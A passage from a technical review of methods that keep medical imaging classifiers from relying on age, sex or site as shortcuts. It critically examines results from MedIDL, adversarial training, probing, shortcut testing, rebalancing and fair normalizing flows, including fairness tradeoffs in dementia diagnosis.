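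These targets form a similarity matrix S<sup>(k)</sup> for each covariate k. For each covariate, MedIDL also applies a separate linear projection to the covariate part and calculates the cosine similarity between people, which is 1 if their projected values point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. This gives a second matrix, Ŝ<sup>(k)</sup>, and the covariate loss is the average squared difference between the two:

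L<sub>cov</sub> = average over k, i and j of (S<sub>ij</sub><sup>(k)</sup> − Ŝ<sub>ij</sub><sup>(k)</sup>)²

People of similar age therefore end up close together, but the path from young to old can curve. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to predicting age with a linear formula, which would force it to be straight.

MedIDL standardises each number in the individual part to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the batch. Zhang and colleagues intend this part to absorb whatever disease and covariates do not explain. Standardising does not ensure that, because a standardised age still reveals a person's age. Finally, a decoder reconstructs the input from all three parts, so that together they preserve the information in it. The total loss is

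L = L<sub>disease</sub> + L<sub>cov</sub> + 0.6 L<sub>reconstruction</sub>.

The loss rewards each part for containing the information it should, but no term penalises information about age, sex or site in the disease part. If age predicts the diagnosis in the training data, including it in the disease part lowers L<sub>disease</sub> and leaves L<sub>cov</sub> unchanged. The three parts have room to duplicate information, because they have 192 numbers in total to represent the encoder's 64. The covariate loss also trains the encoder to include age, sex and site in those 64 numbers, all of which the disease network receives. In adversarial training, the corresponding term has the opposite sign.

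MedIDL extends a method that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues presented in *Graph Disentanglement Learning for fMRI Analysis* (2025) for functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The earlier method had the same three parts, decoder and kinds of loss, with 32 numbers per part, but it added the similarities for all covariates into one matrix. Two people of the same age, sex and site would have a target of 3, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. The matrix also could not distinguish a shared sex from a shared site, because both counted equally. MedIDL solves both problems by using separate projections.

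The table shows MedIDL's accuracy on seven datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the largest group, calculated from the published group sizes.

| Data | Task | People | MedIDL | Best competitor | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | ADHD | 480 | 65.2% | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| Functional MRI | Schizophrenia | 327 | 70.0% | 67.3% | 58.1% |
| Functional MRI | Age-related hearing loss (three groups) | 396 | 86.2% | 84.2% | 38.9% |
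| Diffusion MRI | Schizophrenia (same people) | 327 | 73.4% | 70.1% | 58.1% |
| Diffusion MRI | Parkinson's | 193 | 74.5% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| T1-weighted MRI | Mild cognitive impairment (ADNI) | 439 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 54.2% |
| Chest X-ray | Tuberculosis | 504 | 87.6% | 86.3% | 59.5% |

MedIDL had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on every dataset, but each lead was smaller than the standard deviation of MedIDL's accuracy across the five test folds. For Parkinson's, always predicting "Parkinson's" would have been right more often than MedIDL. The 2025 version had reached 64.4%, 69.0% and 86.3% on the three functional datasets, so the redesign gained about one percentage point on two of them and nothing on the third.

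Higher accuracy would not show that the disease part is free of confounders. In the ADHD data, 71% of the patients but 49% of the controls are boys. A classifier that labeled every boy "ADHD" and every girl "healthy" would be right 62.7% of the time, only 2.5 points below MedIDL. In most of the other datasets, patients and controls have similar ages and proportions of each sex, so a classifier could gain little accuracy by using either. The ADNI patients were on average 2.8 years older than the controls, enough for age alone to give an AUROC of about 60%.

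Zhang and colleagues checked whether the parts had separated. For each person in a test fold, they ranked the other people by similarity in each part, and again by similarity in age, sex or site. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Each covariate's ranking correlated strongly only with the ranking from its own part. But the disease part could pass this check and still encode sex. If one of its 64 numbers indicated sex and the others varied for different reasons, overall similarity would hardly depend on sex, but a probe could easily find that number.

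The MedIDL evaluation included no probes trained on the disease part and no matched or reversed test sets. All test participants came from the same datasets as the training participants, so the results don't show how MedIDL would perform in an unseen cohort.

Removing the covariate part lowered accuracy, by 2.5 points for ADHD in the 2025 version. Zhang and colleagues take this kind of result as evidence that demographic and site differences are the main confounders. The drop could equally mean that learning to recognise sex helped the network use sex to diagnose ADHD, or that the additional task made training more effective. Because linear regression hardly changed accuracy, they also conclude that it fails to correct for confounders, but a successful correction need not raise accuracy on data with the same confounding.

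### Learning normal ageing from repeated scans

A single scan cannot show whether someone's hippocampus is small because of age or disease, or because it always was. Subtracting the representation of an earlier scan from that of a later one removes most of what is stable about a person. In healthy controls, the remaining change is mainly due to ageing, so a network can learn the effects of ageing from controls who are not age-matched to patients.

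*Longitudinal Self-Supervised Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of scans to find one direction in the representation that tracks brain ageing. In ADNI, seven 80-year-old controls had estimated brain ages from 62.9 to 92.5. Patients with Alzheimer's moved along this direction faster than controls, and people with mild cognitive impairment were in between. But the patients moved no faster than the oldest controls, so speed along a single direction cannot separate the disease from advanced age.

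Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Normal Aging From Severity of Disease via Weak Supervision on Longitudinal MRI*, therefore added a second direction for disease severity, perpendicular to the first. Training requires only a label of normal or diseased for each series of scans, not a severity score. Zhang and Shi, in *Surface-based Multi-Axis Longitudinal Disentanglement Using Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), adapted the method and set out its losses. Let Δz be the change between two scans of the same person, a the ageing direction and d the disease direction, both of length 1. Besides reconstructing the scans, training pursues four aims:

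- In controls, Δz should be parallel to a.
- In controls, Δz should have as little as possible along d.
- In patients, the remainder after removing ageing, Δz − (Δz · a)a, should be parallel to d.
- The amount of change along a should have a similar distribution in patients and controls.

If a patient moves 3 units along a and 4 along d in two years, the ageing speed is 1.5 units a year and the disease speed is 2. The last aim trains the network to assign any faster change in patients to the disease. This assumption is sensible if Alzheimer's adds to normal ageing, but it is built into the training. Zhang and Shi therefore find similar ageing speeds in patients and controls largely because they trained the network to produce them.

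The method also assumes that controls are healthy. Some of ADNI's controls could have early Alzheimer's that memory tests miss, and the ageing direction would then include some of the disease's effects. Perpendicular directions do not guarantee independence, because older people could still be further along the disease direction on average, and a probe could use this to predict age.

Ouyang and colleagues applied their method to 632 people from ADNI. Classifiers built on the resulting representation had higher balanced accuracy on two tasks than those built on other pretrained representations. Zhang and Shi used maps of cortical thickness from 1,321 ADNI participants and allowed several disease directions, because Alzheimer's progresses differently in different people. Two directions worked best, with a difference in disease speed between controls and Alzheimer's patients of 0.63 standard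 deviations, compared with 0.54 for one direction. If the speeds are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, 0.63 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 67%.

The advantage of two directions is uncertain, because the result fell to 0.53 with three, rose to 0.61 with four and fell to 0.41 with five. The p-values, as low as 10<sup>−36</sup>, are too small for one measurement per person, so they seem to have been calculated as if repeated measurements of the same people were independent. The representation distinguished people whose mild cognitive impairment later became Alzheimer's from those who remained stable with a balanced accuracy of only 59.5%, compared with 56.9% for one disease direction and 52.5% for an autoencoder without any separation.

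*MRExtrap* (2025) provides more direct evidence that rates of change contain information about disease that age does not. It models each person's brain changes as movement along a straight line in the representation and estimates the speed. The speed was higher in people with mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, and higher still in people with dementia. The groups remained clearly different within five-year age bands. These comparisons used people from the training set, but the method did not learn speed from their diagnoses.

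Researchers can also give the network the information about ageing that it would otherwise have to extract. *Learning-based inference of longitudinal image changes* describes a network that compares two scans and predicts how much a person's dementia rating has worsened. The researchers trained it on 749 people with mild cognitive impairment and supplied the time between scans, along with a term that lets ageing differ by sex. The network then needs the images only to predict the decline that time and sex do not account for. The researchers did not supply the person's age, so the network could still learn to estimate it from the scans if older people decline faster.

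Measuring a rate of change takes at least two scans, usually a year or more apart, and a patient coming to a memory clinic for the first time may have only one.

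## Do the methods remove the shortcut?

The OSCAR experiments showed that a network can contain information about age or sex without relying on it for the diagnosis, so researchers have to test the representation and the diagnosis separately. Removing information about sex from the representation guarantees that the diagnosis does not depend on sex only if the removal is complete, because the classifier can give a large weight to whatever is left.

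### Probing for what remains

The easiest result to report from adversarial training is the confounder predictor's accuracy, but it can be badly misleading. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with Twitter messages. They trained a network to distinguish positive from negative messages and used adversarial training to hide the writer's race, which an earlier project had estimated from wording and location. The two racial groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the confounder predictor was right 49.0% of the time, so race appeared to be fully hidden.

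Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with the same architecture on the same messages. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the figure had been 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information but far from all of it. The method removed less information about the writer's age group, which a new predictor identified 57.3% of the time, down from 59.4%.

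A likely reason is that the confounder predictor lags behind the changing encoder, whereas a new probe learns from a fixed one. Overfitting does not explain the leak, because new probes also beat chance on messages from the adversarial training set. Larger confounder predictors, a higher λ and several predictors at once reduced the leak in some cases but never eliminated it. With ten predictors, the network could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg therefore recommend checking every result with a separately trained probe, preferably on new data.

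When the patients are older than the controls, a probe can also predict age from signs of disease alone. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by training and testing their probes on data in which the main label and the hidden attribute were unrelated. Probing patients and controls separately also avoids this problem.

A simple probe can miss information about sex that the representation contains. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every man and either −1 or 1, equally often, for women. The average is 0 for both sexes, so logistic regression gives the number no weight and does no better than guessing. A probe that can square the number identifies everyone's sex. If a single linear layer makes the diagnosis, it can make little use of such a number, but a classifier with more layers can square it too. A probe should therefore be at least as flexible as the part of the network that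 makes the diagnosis.

Tests can also raise false alarms. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and ran most of them on artificial representations. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. On representations of chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 methods flagged sex, but without those three, only 3 to 5 of 10 did. Any such test is worth running first on data without a shortcut.

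### Testing the diagnosis itself

Matched and reversed test sets show whether a classifier's diagnosis depends on the confounder, whatever its representation contains. Ranking people by sex alone would give an AUROC of 5% on a reversed set in which sex agreed with the diagnosis for 5% of patients and 5% of controls. A classifier that ignored sex would have about the same AUROC on the matched and reversed sets if the disease were equally easy to recognise in men and women.

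The highest score on the reversed set is therefore not always the best result. If a correction went too far and made the classifier link sex to the diagnosis in the wrong direction, the classifier would do better on the reversed set than on the matched one. The reversed set also does not estimate performance in a clinic, where the link between sex and disease would rarely be so extreme.

Matched and reversed sets require enough people with rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder. Researchers who don't have them could simply compare error rates across ages, but unequal errors need not come from a shortcut. The disease may be harder to see in older people, for instance. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed changing how strongly a network encodes age and checking whether the inequality changes with it.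 They tested the idea mainly on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis:

1. They gave the disease classifier a second head that predicts age, and multiplied the gradient this head sends to the encoder by a chosen factor. A positive factor trains the encoder to represent age, and a negative one trains it to hide age, as in adversarial training.
2. They used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gave 125 networks.
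3. They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict age. The larger the probe's average error, the less age information it could find.
4. They used logistic regression to estimate how sensitivity and the false alarm rate changed with age, and averaged the sizes of the two slopes.
5. They calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and the average slope across the networks.

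If age is a shortcut, how strongly a network encodes age should correlate negatively with how equal its errors are across ages. Brown and colleagues checked this by removing selected people from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and diagnosis.

| Training data | Average age gap between people with and without fluid | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
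| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had created, and a weaker one in the original data. The experiment also shows that a probe's ability to predict age from a network reveals little about how much the network uses age. Among networks from which a probe could predict age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average slope was 24 times as steep after training on the biased data as after training on the balanced data. Brown and colleagues describe these slopes as differences in performance of 47% and 1.6% per decade of age, but logistic regression gives changes in odds. If sensitivity were 80% at one age, 47% higher odds would mean a sensitivity of about 85% at an age ten years away, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

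On the biased data, using gradient reversal to hide age roughly halved the slope and slightly lowered the AUROC. Balancing the data worked better. It made errors more equal than in networks trained on the original data, with an average AUROC of 88.3% against 88.2%.

The method gave a less clear answer when it was applied to photographs of skin conditions. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than people with other conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But the rank correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne might look different in older people. However, they had counted a correlation of −0.22 as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, and −0.18 is only slightly weaker, so it would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive.

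The p-values reflect differences between training runs, not between samples of patients, so they do not show whether the result would hold in another group of people. The test also shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how large it is. It works only if the gradient factor changes how much age information the encoder contains, and if the data include enough people of every age to measure errors reliably. Training 125 networks on three-dimensional brain scans would also take a lot of computing.

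### Ten ways of training on confounded images

Müller and Berens used both kinds of test to compare the main corrections. They trained networks with no correction, with rebalancing, and with four other methods, each alone and combined with rebalancing, for ten conditions in total. The four methods were adversarial training and three penalties on dependence between the parts of the representation (distance correlation, mutual information and MMD).

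The most relevant of Müller and Berens's three datasets contains chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and sex as the confounder. They selected training images so that a patient's sex predicted the diagnosis correctly in 95% of them, while keeping both sexes and both diagnoses about equally common. The encoder, a ResNet18, turned each X-ray into four numbers, two for the disease and two for sex. The uncorrected network also had these two parts and a head for each, but no penalty to keep them independent. Adversarial training used a single representation instead of two parts.

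To check whether the disease part contained information about sex, Müller and Berens used that part alone to find the 30 images most similar to each matched test image, then predicted the most common sex among them. This method can find nonlinear patterns. The table shows averages over five networks.

| Training method | AUROC, matched | AUROC, reversed | Accuracy for sex from the disease part | Training time, minutes |
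|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% | 46% | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 64% | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 85% | 72% | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 86% | 84% | 50% | 23 |
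| MMD | 74% | 49% | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 82% | 77% | 60% | 1 |

The uncorrected network had learned real signs of fluid, since its AUROC on the matched set was 79%. It scored 46% on the reversed set, close to guessing, because its use of sex cancelled out those signs when the link was reversed. Probes of the same kind on its disease part were right 85% of the time for sex and 68% for fluid.

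Rebalancing alone solved most of the problem. It also raised the AUROC on the dataset's ordinary test images from 79% to 88%, so the shortcut had hurt performance even when the link was not reversed. Penalising mutual information, or combining distance correlation with rebalancing, scored one point higher on the reversed set than rebalancing alone. That difference means little, because the standard deviation across the five networks was 3 to 5 points for these methods.

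The methods differed more in how much information about sex they left in the representation. After rebalancing, the probe still predicted sex correctly 67% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% after the two methods that scored one point higher. All three did about equally well for reliable diagnosis, but rebalancing was not enough to hide the patient's sex.

Adversarial training had a lower AUROC than rebalancing on both measures, and combining the two gave a lower AUROC than rebalancing alone. Distance correlation hardly helped without rebalancing, possibly because of the conflict Funke and colleagues described between independent parts and linked labels. But the mutual information penalty worked well on the same linked data, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation. Müller and Berens also calculated the distance correlation from batches of only 50 images, which makes it less reliable.

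The other two datasets show more clearly that information about a confounder can remain in a representation without doing much harm. In one, the task was to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 apart from 5 to 9, and the confounder was stroke thickness. In the other, the task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans, and the confounder was an artificial filter that removed some fine detail.

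| Training method | Digits: AUROC, reversed | Digits: accuracy for thickness from the main part | Retina: AUROC, reversed | Retina: accuracy for filter from the disease part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88% | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 64% | 88% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98% | 52% | 98% | 55% |
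| Mutual information | 98% | 48% | 97% | 53% |
| MMD | 91% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97% | 98% | 93% | 96% |

When the network was trained with MMD and rebalancing, a probe could identify stroke thickness almost perfectly, yet the network still recognised the digits with an AUROC of 97% when the link between thickness and digit was reversed. Rebalancing had removed the advantage of using thickness, while the MMD penalty made the two parts similar without making them independent. Relying on the probe alone would have led to rejecting this network.

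Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a penalty protects better against shortcuts than rebalancing alone. For the diagnosis, most of the evidence comes from the retinal scans, where the AUROC was 98% for rebalancing with a distance-correlation penalty and 90% for rebalancing alone. But the results for rebalancing alone varied widely between the five networks, with a standard deviation of 9 points. On the digits and X-rays, the combination was only one point better.

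### Computing time and weaker links

The mutual information penalty was by far the slowest method. It took 52 minutes on the X-rays and more than eight hours on the digits, while distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes on each. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone finished sooner than training without any correction, because it needed two passes through the data instead of nine. This weakens the argument by Fay and colleagues that rebalancing takes more computation, since oversampling makes each pass longer but may require fewer passes.

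Few real datasets link sex to the diagnosis as strongly as these experiments did. Müller and Berens defend the 95% figure by citing a COVID-19 X-ray collection in which nearly all the positive cases came from a single source. They also repeated their experiments with links of other strengths, always testing on the reversed set. For the digits, no method helped much until the link exceeded 85%. For the retinal scans, improvements appeared at about 90% to 93%. For the X-rays, several methods, including rebalancing and the mutual information penalty, already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing did worse once the link exceeded 90%.

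A moderate link can therefore create a shortcut worth correcting when the confounder is sex, but the benefit is likely to be smaller in practice than on a test set that reverses the link. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared bias corrections across many medical imaging datasets and found that none was significantly better than ordinary training on any of its measures, whether the test data resembled the training data or came from elsewhere. Because it ranked the methods across datasets, it could have missed one that helps with a single strong confounder but makes little difference otherwise.

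The setting was also favourable to the corrections. Müller and Berens knew the confounder in advance, and it had only two values. They warn that a network may start using another shortcut once a correction removes the first, which a test for a single confounder would not reveal. Each part of the representation had only two numbers, and plots showed that the disease part sometimes used just one dimension. Keeping sex out of what is almost a single disease score is much easier than keeping it out of a representation with hundreds of numbers.

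Choosing a method's settings, such as λ, is another difficulty. In each fold, Müller and Berens selected the network with the lowest loss on validation images. If the validation data contain the same link as the training data, this can favour a network that uses the shortcut. Selecting on matched data would be better, if researchers have enough.

### Erasing sex from larger representations

Parikh and colleagues tried to remove sex from a network's representations of chest X-rays while training it to diagnose fluid in the lungs (oedema) or an enlarged heart. They used DenseNet121, which normally represents each image as 1,024 numbers. After ordinary training, the best probe predicted sex from the representation with an AUROC of 98%. After adversarial training, the AUROC was still 95%. A version meant to hide sex separately among people with and without the disease did no better.

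Even so, the difference in error rates between men and women after standard adversarial training averaged less than 4 points. Similar error rates therefore do not show that the representation has lost its information about sex. Parikh and colleagues add that such differences can shrink because the diagnosis gets worse. For example, a network that gave everyone the same answer would treat men and women identically but would be useless for diagnosis.

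Fair normalizing flows gave better results. They pass the representations of men and women through separate reversible transformations so that the outputs have similar distributions. At the strongest setting, the AUROC for sex fell to between 60% and 64%, depending on the diagnosis and the kind of invariance, while performance on the diagnoses fell by about one point or less. On five tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, the lowest figures for marginal invariance were 52% to 58%. No method in the main experiments achieved exact invariance.

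Parikh and colleagues also probed the final disease score, which is all that the diagnosis uses. For oedema, they did this separately among people with and without the condition. After ordinary training, sex could be predicted from the score with an AUROC of at most 61%, compared with 98% from the representation. With the class-conditional flow, the AUROC was 51% from the score and 59% from the representation. Most of the information about sex in the representation thus had little influence on the diagnosis. Probing the score takes little computation, since it needs no additional networks like the 125 in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. But it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real difference in disease severity between men and women.

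In an exploratory comparison, Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of many other methods on oedema. The table shows a selection, with a range for methods they tried at several settings.

| Method | AUROC for oedema | Highest AUROC for sex from any probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84% | 96% |
| LEACE, which removes linear information | 84% | 96% |
| LEACE after adding random nonlinear features | 82–84% | 83–91% |
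| Compression into fewer numbers, with no attempt to hide sex | 83% | 55–80% |
| Several confounder predictors at once | 81–83% | 52–77% |
| MMD between the sexes | 80–82% | 51–65% |
| Obliviator, a nonlinear erasure method | 75–76% | 50–51% |

LEACE is designed to stop linear probes from predicting an attribute, but nonlinear probes still recognised sex as well as before. Adding random nonlinear features before applying LEACE removed more of the information about sex. Linear probes then did little better than guessing, but nonlinear probes still had an AUROC of at least 83%, so a researcher who used only linear probes would have concluded that the erasure had worked.

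Compressing the representation lowered the figure to as little as 55%, even with no penalty for containing information about sex. With MMD, only the version with a two-number representation passed the researchers' near-chance test. These results suggest that the two-number disease parts used by Müller and Berens made removal easier, and that the same penalties might leave much more behind in a larger representation.

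Another method added random noise to the representation. It passed when the probe was given one noisy version of each X-ray, but failed when the probe was given several, because averaging them cancels the noise. Obliviator removed almost all information about sex, but lowered the AUROC for oedema by more than 8 points.

Parikh and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and different settings might work better. They do not present the results as general failures of the methods. But the results show that a method's mathematical guarantee applies only to the kind of information it covers, and that several kinds of probe are needed to check it.

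### Few comparable tests on brain scans

Neither Müller and Berens nor Parikh and colleagues used brain scans, and few comparable tests have been done on brain MRI. Zhao and colleagues came close by combining a retrained age predictor with an age-matched test for HIV, but they did not use a reversed test set or compare CF-Net with rebalancing.

Fay and colleagues tested MIMM-X on matched and reversed sets of brain MRI slices, and found that its accuracy depended on both the penalty and the extra weight it gives to tasks with a large error. The full method reached 82.8% accuracy on the reversed set. A network with the same adjustable weights for tasks and confounders but no penalty reached only 42.9%. When they kept the penalty and dropped the extra weight for tasks with a large error, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

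Age was the target in that experiment, not a confounder, so the experiment does not show whether the same method could remove age from an Alzheimer's classifier. Removing age is likely to be harder than removing sex from a chest X-ray, because the signs of ageing and Alzheimer's overlap. Age is also continuous, so a method that hides whether someone is over 70 could still reveal whether they are 72 or 88.

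Brain-imaging datasets are also usually much smaller than the set of about 100,000 X-rays available to Müller and Berens. In a brain study with 200 patients and a 95% link between sex and diagnosis, only 10 patients would have the sex that is rarer for their diagnosis. Rebalancing would give those 10 as much total weight as the other 190, reducing the effective sample size to 38. A reversed test for age would require many young patients and healthy old people, in addition to those needed for training. For future tests, Müller and Berens suggest using larger collections such as UK Biobank and the German National Cohort, examining several confounders at once, and using larger representations.

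## When removing age or sex information does harm

If a method removed every trace of age from a representation, a dementia classifier built on it would diagnose the same share of people at 60 as at 85. Parikh and colleagues argue that such a classifier must make errors wherever the disease is more common in one group, even if the scan shows the disease clearly. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) made an earlier version of this argument in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*. They give the example of breast cancer, which a classifier would be wrong to find equally often in men and women.

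### Why equal rates of diagnosis cause errors

The classifier's only input is the representation. If the representation has the same distribution at every age, so does anything the classifier calculates from it, including the predicted risk and, with a single threshold, the final classification. Marginal invariance therefore forces the classifier to flag the same share of people, q, in every group, which fairness researchers call demographic parity.

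A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share flagged and the share who are ill. If 40 people out of 100 are ill and the classifier flags 25, it must miss at least 15 patients. With e for the error rate and π for the prevalence in each of two groups,

e<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub> ≥ |q − π<sub>0</sub>| + |q − π<sub>1</sub>| ≥ |π<sub>0</sub> − π<sub>1</sub>|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this bound holds for any encoder and classifier. At least one group must have at least half of the total error.

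Take a disease that affects 10% of younger people and 40% of older people, and a scan that shows it perfectly. An unconstrained classifier could get everyone right. Under marginal invariance, these are the fewest errors it can make:

| Share flagged in both groups | Errors per 100 younger people | Errors per 100 older people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 missed patients | 40 missed patients | 50 |
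| 10% | None | 30 missed patients | 30 |
| 25% | 15 false alarms | 15 missed patients | 30 |
| 40% | 30 false alarms | None | 30 |

In the second row, the classifier misses three quarters of the older patients. If nine out of ten people in the test set were younger, its overall accuracy would still be 97%.

The encoder also must detect age in order to hide it. To produce the third row, it must make some healthy younger people look ill and some older patients look healthy, which requires distinguishing younger people from older ones. Petersen and colleagues point out that invariance can therefore require a network to treat people differently even when they have the same signs of disease.

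In this example, even correct diagnoses carry some information about age. Because 80% of the patients are older, someone who knew only the diagnoses could guess a person's age group correctly 65% of the time if the two groups were equally large. A probe that reaches the same accuracy therefore does not show that the classifier uses age as a shortcut.

Exact invariance is rare in practice. If the shares flagged differ slightly between groups, the minimum sum of errors falls by that difference. The bound also matters little for a classifier that is already far from perfect. If it is wrong about 20% of people in each group, its errors sum to 40 points, above the minimum of 30.

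For an imperfect classifier, the more important problem is that the errors become unequal. Let s be the sensitivity and f the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. The shares flagged then differ by

(π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>0</sub>)(s − f).

With a sensitivity of 80% and false alarms for 20% of healthy people, the classifier flags 26% of the younger group and 44% of the older one. The difference disappears only if the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, but then the classifier is useless because it flags healthy people as often as patients. To flag equal shares of both groups, a useful classifier must miss more of the older patients, raise more false alarms among younger people, or both.

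Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this for whole representations. When prevalence differs between groups, a representation with both marginal and class-conditional invariance contains no information about the disease. They also calculate how far a useful classifier must depart from these two conditions. The between-group gap in the share flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in s and f, must be at least |π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>0</sub>|(s − f), which is 18 points in this example.

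### Hiding age separately among patients and controls

Class-conditional invariance requires sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to be the same at every age. The share of people flagged can still vary with prevalence, as with the 26% and 44% above, so a perfect classifier can meet this requirement.

It also continues to hold when prevalence changes. If a disease becomes more common among older people but looks the same on a scan, the distributions of representations within patients and within controls stay the same, and only the proportion of patients to controls changes. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that error rates that are equal across groups stay equal after any such change, whereas the shares of each group that are flagged generally don't.

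Parikh and colleagues checked this on tabular data. They trained on groups with equal prevalence, then tested on groups with increasingly different prevalence. With marginal invariance, the gap between groups in the share flagged grew from 2 to 19 points. With class-conditional invariance, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 5 to 3 points. The guarantee would not hold if prevalence rose because doctors started diagnosing milder cases, since the patients' scans would then look different too.

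One harm is that the predicted risks become wrong. In the example, a positive result means a 31% chance of disease for a younger person and a 73% chance for an older one. But two people with the same representation must get the same predicted risk. If the groups are equally large, the best single figure is 57%, which is much too high for the younger person and too low for the older one. A clinic that knows the patient's age can correct the odds afterwards, as it would after rebalancing. If the groups differ in prevalence only because of recruitment, the mismatch with the training data may not be a fault, as Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*.

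### Hidden differences in severity

The other harm arises because one diagnosis covers people at very different stages of a disease. Jones and colleagues give the example of a group whose patients are diagnosed later, so the disease looks more severe on their scans.

Such differences could be large in dementia, because diagnosis often comes years after the first symptoms. *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia* (Kusoro, Roche and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and found an average delay of 3.5 years. *A Bayesian analysis of diagnostic timelines* compared several dementias with late-onset Alzheimer's. Diagnosis took about 18 months longer for people with the young-onset behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and 13 months longer for those with young-onset semantic dementia, which affects the understanding of words. It came 11 months sooner for one other young-onset type, and the remaining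 groups did not differ. These comparisons mix age with the kind of dementia, so they do not show how much of the delay is due to age.

Suppose that doctors diagnose younger patients late, so that 70% of them have severe disease, compared with 30% of older patients. Class-conditional invariance does not allow the representation to record severity as it is, because its distribution would differ between the two groups of patients. The encoder could instead give a high value to the worst 70% of each group:

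| Value in the representation | Per 100 younger patients | Per 100 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 severe | 30 severe, 40 mild |
| Low | 30 mild | 30 mild |

A high value now indicates severe disease in a younger patient, but more often mild disease in an older one. The encoder could also satisfy the condition by discarding severity, but the classifier would then be equally confident about obvious and doubtful cases. CF-Net avoids this particular problem because it removes age information only among controls, so patients' representations can still vary with age.

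### Age in the diagnosis of dementia

Age raises the risk of dementia, and it also changes what a given amount of shrinkage means. Doctors often rate shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe by eye, from 0 for none to 4 for severe. *Practical use of visual medial temporal lobe atrophy cut-off scores* compared CT scans of 832 people with Alzheimer's and 333 people who had only a subjective sense of decline. The best cut-off rose with age:

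| Age | Score that suggests Alzheimer's | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1.0 or more | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| 65–74 | 1.5 or more | 73.7% | 84.6% |
| 75–84 | 2.0 or more | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| 85 and over | 2.0 or more | 84.0% | 62.5% |

A score of 1.5 is abnormal at 70 but normal at 80. A classifier could not apply both rules using a representation that contained the score but nothing about age. An encoder could instead record how far the score departs from the norm for the person's age, which would hide age among healthy people, but it would first have to estimate age from the scan. Clinics already adjust for age. According to *Medial temporal lobe atrophy is associated with age and pathologies*, many treat a score below 2 as normal before 75 and a score below 3 as normal after that.

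Even with the right cut-off for each age, balanced accuracy falls from 85% in the youngest group to 73% in the oldest. Class-conditional invariance would require the same error rates at every age. A method that cannot improve diagnosis in the oldest people can achieve this only by making diagnosis worse in younger people. A network that uses the whole scan might lose less accuracy with age than a single visual score does.

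The signs of disease also vary with age. *MRI Visual Ratings of Brain Atrophy and White Matter Hyperintensities*, a study of 2,934 people at an Amsterdam memory clinic, found that shrinkage of the parietal lobes increased with age in controls but was high at every age in Alzheimer's patients. In the medial temporal lobe, shrinkage increased faster with age in patients than in controls, although the CT study had found similar increases in both groups. In both studies, the medial temporal score worked best in people under 65. A network that represented these patterns accurately would violate class-conditional invariance.

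### Tests on tabular data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues measured the effects of both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The groups were defined by sex or race, not age. They removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them, to widen the difference in prevalence. They compared ordinary training with the two versions of fair normalizing flows, the method that had hidden the most information about group membership in their main experiments.

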